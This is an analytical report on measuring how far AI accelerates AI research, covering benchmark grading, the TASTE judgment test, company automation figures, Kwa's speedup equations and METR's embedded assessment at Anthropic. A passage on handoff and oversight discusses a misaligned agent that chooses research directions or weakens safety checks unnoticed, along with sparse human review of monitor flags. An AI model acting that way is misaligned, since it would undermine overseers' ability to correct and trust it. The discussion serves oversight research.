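The developers in METR's first two trials had to satisfy a human reviewer, whereas code in most benchmarks only has to pass automatic tests. In a March note, METR (2026) compared these two standards on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real software issues. It asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, whether they would accept code that had passed the tests, written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, it found that they would have rejected roughly half of the code. If that share applied to a model that scores 60%, maintainers would accept its code as submitted for only about 30% of the issues.

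This result is a reason to be cautious about treating a benchmark score as a measure of usefulness. METR doesn't treat it as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because they had no chance to read comments on their rejected code and try again, as a human developer would.

*Introducing FrontierCode*, from the AI coding tool company Cognition, presents a benchmark built around the stricter standard. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), maintainers from 36 open-source projects made the tasks by hand, spending more than 40 hours on each, and wrote down what they would require before accepting a change. Some requirements are "blockers", which would stop a maintainer from accepting the code. A change can fix the bug and still fail a blocker by running too slowly or altering parts of the program it should have left alone. Other criteria, such as readability, affect quality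 but wouldn't necessarily stop a merge. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines tests the agent cannot see with the maintainers' criteria.

Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. Its issues are hard as well as strictly graded, so if a model scores lower on it than on an older test, the gap doesn't show how much the grading matters. METR's comparison is clearer evidence about grading because METR applied both standards to the same code.

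FrontierCode also shows that experts can write down some of their judgment as grading criteria. Once a maintainer has spent 40 hours doing this, others can grade any number of attempts, and a developer could train a model on similar criteria. This works only when an expert can describe a good answer in advance. Maintainers usually can, but a researcher choosing between two untested ideas often can't.

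### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

A judgment task is one where nobody can check the quality of the work quickly or automatically. Kinniment and colleagues included some in METR's November 2026 update, along with the longer tasks that extended the time horizon trend.

In one of these trials, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, quotes METR's grades. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The article also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR's own grades are the safer guide, and they suggest that the models have improved but are still marginal. However, the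 judges all work for one organisation, and verbal grades don't measure the size of the improvement. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which it listed among the five tasks in its September tests of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes 951 critiques of short position texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, each rated by a human expert. The expert gives an overall rating and also rates how central the criticised point is to the text, how strongly the critique attacks it, and whether the critique is correct, clear, focused on a single issue and free of irrelevant material ("dead weight").

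A model then rates the same critiques. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which applied the test to smaller models, gives the formula for how far a model's ratings are from the expert's:

loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

Each Δ is the difference between the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, so a perfect match has a loss of zero. When the expert rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, the loss includes only the overall and clarity ratings, each with a weight of one half.

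Suppose a critique sounds confident but fails. The expert gives it 0.2 overall, 0.8 for centrality, 0.25 for strength and 0.5 for correctness. A model misled by the tone gives it 0.6 overall, 0.8 for centrality, 0.75 for strength and 0.8 for correctness, and agrees with the expert on everything else. The loss is 0.5 × 0.4 for the overall score, plus 0.2 × 0.4 for the product of centrality and strength, plus 0.1 × 0.3 for correctness, or 0.31.

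This test uses hundreds of critiques, so luck affects its results less than it would with a handful of evaluation designs. Its weakness is that the answer key can be wrong, in which case a model loses points for correctly disagreeing with an expert. Cooper and colleagues found that letting models reason before they answer doesn't typically improve their ratings. Reasoning models brought much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, so the methods behind that progress may help less here.

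### Choosing between research proposals

The closest test to choosing a research direction is *TASTE*, The AI Safety Taste Evaluation (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). It measures whether models can pick the AI safety proposal that experienced researchers prefer.

They started from 93 proposals by human researchers, had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that could have prompted them, and added questions of their own. The model then wrote new proposals to answer the questions. For each question, four safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the text.

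Even experts had an estimated agreement of only 53% before discussion, when coin flips would give 50%. It rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments that the researchers made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

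The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, although both were among the strongest on general agentic benchmarks. Almost all models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

With 92 pairs, someone who guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so Fable 5's lead over the other models could be luck. The test can still detect a large improvement, since a model that truly agreed with researchers 77% of the time would almost certainly have scored above 65%. To measure a model's agreement to within five percentage points, Baig and colleagues would need about 370 pairs.

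The models' errors may also have a pattern. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, and guessing would produce a score that low less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. A consistent bias should be easier to train away than a general lack of judgment.

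The labels also record what researchers preferred, which may differ from what would have worked. If the researchers share a mistaken preference, a model with better judgment would lose points for disagreeing with them.

### A lasting bottleneck, or a lag

One interpretation of these results is that judgment will remain a bottleneck that benchmarks miss. If j is the share of research time that goes on judgment AI can't speed up, and AI makes all the other work s times faster, research as a whole speeds up by:

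1 / (j + (1 − j) / s)

If tasks that need judgment take up 40% of research time (j) and AI makes the remaining, checkable tasks 10 times as fast (s), research as a whole goes 2.2 times as fast. Raising s to 100 increases the overall speedup only to 2.5 times. Scores on checkable tasks could therefore keep rising while research barely got any faster.

On the other interpretation, weak judgment matters less when experiments are fast and cheap. Suppose one in four of an expert's ideas works, but only one in 20 of an AI's. The expert needs four experiments on average to find a good idea, and the AI needs 20. If each AI-run experiment costs a tenth as much, the AI finds a good idea at half the expert's cost, despite its much worse judgment. Models may also learn from all those results and eventually close the gap in judgment.

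This depends on what makes experiments expensive. Suppose each one costs $1,000 in staff time and $1,000 in computing, and AI removes only the staff time. Finding a good idea now costs $20,000 with the AI and $8,000 with the expert. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considered this limit from computing costs after METR reported that AI might have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Davidson argues that a doubling from extra labour alone would rule out the strongest claims that computing power holds research back, but that the limit could still appear later. The value of some algorithms may also be visible only in very large training runs, where trying 20 ideas would be expensive.

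So far the evidence is mixed. METR's grades for evaluation design improved within a year, which suggests a lag. Almost all models score close to chance on TASTE, but the test is too small to detect a modest improvement. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, mainly because of its performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D. Each attempt in such a contest gets a clear result, so a model can succeed by trial and error, and its success is little evidence of judgment.

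A better test would give identical AI agents the same computing budget and randomly assign either experienced researchers or the AI to choose each project's direction. Judges would then rate the results without knowing who had chosen. If the researchers' projects stayed clearly ahead even with large budgets and newer models, judgment would look like a lasting bottleneck. If the AI's projects caught up as the budget grew, the AI would be making up for poor taste by running more experiments, and a low score on TASTE would be little reassurance about the pace of AI research. A larger version of TASTE, run on several generations of models, would also help. Flat scores would suggest a bottleneck, while steady gains a year or two behind those in coding would suggest that judgment was only lagging.

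How well trial and error makes up for weak judgment may depend on the field. An engineer who wants a model to train faster can try an idea and measure how long training takes. Baig and colleagues point out that safety research often involves forecasting the risks of future systems, or deciding whether a model is being deceptive, which requires working out what it believes and intends. Quick experiments can answer few of these questions. If trial and error makes up for weak judgment only where results are easy to check, AI could speed up capabilities research well before it speeds up safety research.

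## Company figures on AI doing AI research

AI companies can watch their own systems do research every day, on real tasks that no outside evaluator could set. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures on how much of their research AI was doing, but they counted different things.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its code that Claude writes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, cites it as more than 90% of the code Anthropic merges into its codebase. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

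The other main figure is the share of research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, covers how much of this work AI does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic rates AI's role in the work on a scale from 0 (no involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. At level 4, AI leads and people supervise.

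In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. Claude led 26% of all the work, up from under 1% in February. Roughly two-thirds of the work was therefore at level 3, the level just below "leads".

Anthropic's own models rated the tasks, so the 26% depends on how they separate level 3 from level 4. If a slightly more lenient rater had moved one in five level 3 tasks to level 4, the figure would have been about 39%. The rise since February is harder to attribute to the rating standard, unless that standard changed too.

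### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measured how much the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Pistillo and colleagues give a figure of 5.7 by November.

As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power than in 2025.

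OpenAI's success rates are more informative. For the September report, an AI classifier looked at what researchers had asked agents to do, estimated how long each task would take a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It published new figures in November with an updated method, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

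| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

Counting only unaided successes makes a large difference to these figures. In the September report, a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so OpenAI's success rate for those tasks would have more than doubled if it had included assisted successes.

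OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose that in March agents succeed on 40% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and researchers assign equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 25%. By October the agents succeed on 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, but researchers now trust them more, and 80% of the tasks they assign are hard. The overall rate rises only three points, to 28%, even though the rate rose by half on easy tasks and doubled on hard ones. Splitting the tasks by length, as OpenAI does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

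### What Google DeepMind counted

Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company also found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

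The steady index is evidence about the pace of progress itself, unlike the shares of code and tasks. But in an interview reported by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both could be true if improvements are getting harder to find, because AI may then be doing a lot of the work while the overall pace stays the same. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of newer models than the October figures covered. His remark is weak evidence of acceleration because it didn't include a number.

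### Why nobody can rank the companies

The headline figures look like scores on one scale, but each is a share of something different:

| Company | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | over 90% written by Claude | code merged into its codebase |
| Anthropic | 26% led by Claude | all AI research and development work |
| OpenAI | 46% completed unaided | two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave to agents |
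| Google DeepMind | 12% with no human steering or contribution | code changes |

Anthropic's 90% and Google DeepMind's 12% could describe the same work. Suppose that out of 100 equally long code changes, people write 10 alone and AI writes 90, and that a person steers or adds a little to 78 of those 90. AI has then written about 90% of the code, but only 12% of the changes were made without a person. Someone who compared the two percentages would wrongly conclude that one company was far ahead.

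OpenAI's 46% covers only the tasks that researchers hand to an agent. If they handed over half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would be completing 23% of all such tasks. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

Even hours of agent work aren't comparable between companies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1. That is nearly twice OpenAI's ratio for the same month, but Anthropic's ratio covers the whole company, including sales and legal staff, and counts only one kind of agent. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If the agents' hours include waiting at that rate,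 only about 1.2 of every 6 are work.

Changes in one company's figures over time are more useful than differences between companies' figures, as long as the company keeps its method the same. OpenAI's unaided success rates and Anthropic's figure for the share of work led by AI both rose steeply in 2026, which is good evidence that agents were taking on more of the research but much weaker evidence that research was moving faster.

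### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Suppose a research project takes 40 hours, half of it coding and half other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes coding eight times faster, the coding takes 2.5 hours instead of 20. The other work still takes 20 hours, so the project takes 22.5 hours and research goes about 1.8 times as fast (40 / 22.5). Even if coding took no time, research would go only twice as fast.

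Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. That figure doesn't fit this example, in which the team finishes 1.8 times as many projects and so writes only 1.8 times as much code. If every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work, the amount of code can at most double. Either Anthropic's researchers had moved to work that uses more code, or the code itself had changed.

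Kwa assumes the first, and uses a standard economic formula in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values people suggested when asked. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. This is a researcher speedup, meaning AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything 2.83 times as fast.

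The result depends heavily on β. With β at 0.3 the speedup is 1.9, and with β at 0.7 it is 4.3.

It depends surprisingly little on how well code can replace other work. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the fixed mix of the 40-hour project σ is 0, and in the formula above it is 1. For other values, Kwa uses two equations:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

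U is the researcher speedup, g is how many times faster an hour of coding goes, and M is the rise in code output, which is 8. Kwa's solutions include these:

| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

When code substitutes poorly for other work, researchers spend the time they save on other things, so coding must have become extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. When it substitutes well, they spend most of their week coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects almost cancel out.

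They cancel only because 8 happens to be close to e² (about 7.4), as Kwa points out. The filing's figure of 45 isn't directly comparable to the 8, because it has a different baseline and counts engineers rather than contributors. But putting 45 into the same equations gives a researcher speedup of 3.7 when σ is 0.5 and 12.2 when σ is 2. For a rise that large, outsiders would need to know σ as well as the amount of code to estimate the speedup.

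### Whether the code is worth as much as before

Kwa's estimate assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI and that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research.

AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers' code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to about 4.4-fold.

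AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa adjusted for this, the researcher speedup fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. Adjusting for length as well lowered it to between 1.84 and 2.08. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on one another. Some people may also write more code because it has become fun.

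If AI code is both 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it contributes nothing, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold and the researcher speedup to 1.6-fold. Kwa thinks such large effects are unlikely and estimates that coding agents speed up researchers about 2.5-fold, though he notes that others at METR disagree. If AI also brought a 1.3-fold gain in work other than coding, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

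Evidence from ordinary software suggests that much of the extra code adds little. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of their AI use. With successive generations of AI tools, the developers' commits (saved code changes) rose by 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the paper found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

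They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, meaning AI is a poor replacement for the human part of the work. In Kwa's equations, a σ of 0.25 would require coding at Anthropic to have become about 270 times faster and to take up less than 2% of researchers' time, which isn't believable. If AI research resembles ordinary software development in this respect, much of Anthropic's extra code must be worth less than the old code. The comparison is loose, though, because Kwa's σ describes how well coding replaces other research work, not how well AI replaces people.

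### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI progress also depends on computing power, so it speeds up less than researchers do. Kwa uses a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is the researcher speedup to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays fixed, a researcher speedup of 2.5 makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires a speedup of about 3.5.

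Estimates of the researcher speedup needed to double the pace of AI progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about 5 times. It disputes Anthropic's estimate, which it takes to mean about 40 times. If the pace of progress grows as a power of researcher speedup, and only the power differs between estimates, a speedup of 2.5 times makes progress 1.7 times as fast on Kwa's figure, 1.5 times on Redwood's and 1.2 times on Anthropic's.

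This helps explain how Anthropic could report eight times as much code and also say, in April, that AI's effect on its progress was "well short of" a doubling. But the effect could matter a great deal. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which under Greenblatt's rule would multiply research input by about 1.6 a year, on top of any gain from AI labour.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that even full automation of tasks would cause a sudden change. Responding to Anthropic's chart of AI-led work, he argued that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but he sees only a moderate rise in how fast they release software.

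Wilmers and colleagues found such a bottleneck at Anthropic, where even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. The bottleneck may not last. Employees are already building tools to keep track of their agents, and a company under competitive pressure has a reason to hand more of the checking to AI.

### Naam's comparison with time horizons

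Outsiders can use OpenAI's success rates to compare benchmark results with real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued on 21 November that forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do inside companies. He put the leading models' 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the one in Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

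The 26.7 hours is a projection from ECI scores, not a METR measurement. This kind of projection uses models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon to estimate how the two are related, then applies that relationship to other models. At recent rates, ECI rises about 15 points a year while METR's horizon doubles about three times, so each doubling corresponds to roughly five points. A five-point error in a model's score would therefore double or halve its projected horizon. The projection also assumes that the relationship holds for tasks longer than those METR could measure well.

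The ratio of 133 combines the gap between benchmark tasks and real work with the gap between the best available model and the models behind the company's data. When Naam matched the models, the ratio fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. With the same 12 minutes for real work, the matched projection for OpenAI is about 6.6 hours, a quarter of the original 26.7 hours. That factor of four comes from a difference of about ten ECI points between the models, not from the messiness of real work, so 33 is the relevant ratio for Naam's argument about benchmarks.

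Naam's figure of 12 minutes seems about right, judging by the data EconoTimes reports. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the two October success rates, with typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes. However, the curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizon lies well outside their range.

### Objections to the comparison

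One of three reader objections that Naam lists is that some real tasks are impossible, because the researcher asked for something that couldn't work or the agent lacked access to a system it needed. METR's tasks have known solutions, so its success rates can approach 100%. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Removing that 15% and refitting the curve raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 34. The same correction would cut Naam's ratio from 33 to about 16, so the objection is a good one but leaves most of the gap unexplained.

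Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Naam used little Anthropic data, and blames the company for not publishing the kind of detail that OpenAI has published. A large lead would weaken any claim about the whole industry, but it wouldn't affect the ratio of 33, which compares the projected and actual performance of OpenAI's own models.

The third is that ECI might not be the ideal measure. Its errors matter, but they could explain a ratio of 33 on their own only if the conversion were off by five doublings, or about 25 ECI points, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

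A difference in the human times probably explains more. METR's times come from contractors new to each task, who are probably slower than an expert familiar with the work. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long the task would take a person. If that estimate is for one of the company's own researchers, a task that counts as two hours for METR might count as 30 minutes for OpenAI, which alone would produce a ratio of four. OpenAI's researchers can also interrupt an agent at any time, sometimes because they have changed their minds, and the task then no longer counts as unaided.

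Corrections like these could shrink the gap to a single-digit multiple, but nobody has measured them well enough to say. Some gap is likely anyway, because real research tasks have vaguer goals than benchmark tasks and depend more on other people's work. Naam is right that METR's horizon is not the length of job a company can give an agent and leave unsupervised.

Whether Naam's other claim holds, that real-world ability is growing far more slowly than forecast, depends on which success rate is used. The same curve-fitting gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes for March, so that horizon grew by only about a quarter in seven months. But the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling about every five months. METR's horizon was doubling every 3.6 months by November. On these rough numbers, agents at OpenAI quickly got better at finishing hard tasks some of the time,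 but only slowly became reliable on short ones.

### What companies could report instead

Much of the uncertainty about these figures is due to missing data that companies could collect. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. One of them, how researchers divide their time, would help with Kwa's problem. In Kwa's equations, σ is about 0.5 if Anthropic's researchers now spend 17% of their time coding, and about 2 if they spend 83%. The same data would show which tasks had become bottlenecks.

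Three more of the measures would help to show how far AI is replacing people:

- **Researcher headcount:** A company that makes the same progress with fewer researchers has probably automated some of their work.
- **Distribution of computing power:** Outsiders could see how much goes to each use, such as experiments or running agents.
- **Capital share:** This is the share of research spending that goes on things such as computing rather than on staff. It should rise as AI takes over researchers' work.

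Each measure can mislead by itself. A company that spends $300 million on staff and $700 million on computing has a capital share of 70%. If it buys another $500 million of chips for a bigger training run, the share rises to 80%, even though AI hasn't replaced anyone. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures together.

Other proposed measures track oversight. Companies would record how much they use AI in high-stakes decisions, what permissions their AI systems have, and each incident in which an AI system subverted the company's controls. They would also recheck past work to find out how often AI's errors had got through review. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI made more of the important decisions while its work showed more defects. They rate the checks of past work as the most laborious of these measures. They also suggest that companies could give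 governments the sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals.

Retrospective checks would fill a gap in what companies now publish. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand. People review about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all records. This is reassuring only if the monitors rarely miss anything serious, and the number of flags doesn't show how much they miss.

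Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" for the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents, and divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. They find that companies are close to handing over the work itself, are quickly handing over review, and have made the least progress in handing over decisions. They worry most about decisions, because a misaligned agent that chose research directions or approved deployments could shape its successors without anyone noticing.

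Anthropic's 26% figure does not support the conclusion the report's summary draws from it, that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI. An agent can lead a piece of engineering work without any power to approve a release, and the body of the report says that people still make the consequential decisions.

The figure is hard to interpret partly because it is a total. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report by category of task, since a total can hide a line of research that AI runs entirely by itself. Suppose a company's research has ten categories of equal size. AI might lead 26% of the work in each, with people closely involved in all ten. Or it might lead all of the work in two categories, such as building safety tests and monitoring other agents, and 7.5% in each of the other eight. The total is 26% in both cases, but in the second,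 a misaligned AI could weaken the company's safety checks with no person working alongside it who might notice.

They propose that a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, set up a task force to quickly write a minimum reporting standard. Shared categories and definitions would let outsiders compare companies and notice when a company changes its method from one publication to the next.

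## Outside assessors with inside access

A reporting standard would make company figures easier to compare, but the companies would still be measuring themselves. In 2026 METR instead sent staff to work inside Anthropic, where they looked for evidence that AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

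### Eleven weeks inside

METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic also gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and figures on computing power, headcount and AI use. They saw the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and its forecasts for a future model.

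Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR never tried the unreleased models itself and hadn't asked to. It could question researchers about what the scores meant, but it couldn't rerun a test or set a harder one. As a result, a mistake in Anthropic's records could have carried over into METR's estimate.

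Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its work. Anthropic did give METR free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

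METR alone decided its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

Anthropic also cancelled METR's planned check of how the company split its computing power between capabilities and safety. It did so midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The cancellation isn't evidence of what METR would have found, but it leaves Anthropic's own figures on its computing power without an outside check.

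### How METR arrived at a factor of two

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double their earlier pace. The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025:

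| Basis of the estimate | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

A ratio of 1.9 means one year brought nearly two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include.

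The wider range comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, which affects how far apart the strongest models appear on the index. Suppose models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 a year afterwards. If the scale exaggerates distances at the top, and the later gain should count as only 11 points, the ratio of the later gain to the earlier one falls from 1.9 to 1.1. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

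METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would be a reason to prefer the figure from its models alone.

The choice of dates may matter too. According to nostalgebraist's analysis, OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. METR's earlier period would then include much of OpenAI's fast growth, which would raise the earlier rate for the industry and shrink the ratio. In that case, a ratio of 1.9 could be right for Anthropic and 1.4 for the industry.

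METR also used evidence that Anthropic redacted, including key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR's full case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be true, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.

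### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that the cause was reinforcement learning.

If the earlier pace is 1 and the current pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2).

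The published support for the 80% is thin. One researcher said that colleagues had left some experiments untried because coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that AI now let them test far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redactions. Cotra took no part in METR's project and did not see the unredacted text. Outsiders can therefore check some of the evidence that Anthropic sped up, but they have to take the cause largely on trust.

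AI was mostly helping people do research. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

Forecasts depend heavily on that last finding. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which each gain in speed helps produce the next, reaches superintelligence within a year. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR examined, so outsiders can't judge how likely one of them is to interrupt the process.

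### Why staff can feel 12 times faster

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees voted with emoji reactions on how much the most capable internal model helped them. In October, they said on average that it made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Exaggeration may explain part of the gap between 12 and 2. In a May survey by METR (2026), people who use AI tools reported median gains of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Someone who finishes a task in a third of the time may spend the hours saved on something less useful.

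Even if 12 is accurate, it can fit with a doubling of progress. Redwood Research reads such figures as researcher speedups, which apply only to labour. Cotra explains in three steps why so much extra labour might only double the pace:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If each contributed half of the earlier progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If methods contributed two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough.
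2. Finding better methods takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Tripling it takes nine times the labour.
3. When discoveries come faster, the easy ones also run out faster. Each further improvement takes more work, so the labour needed to sustain the new pace keeps growing.

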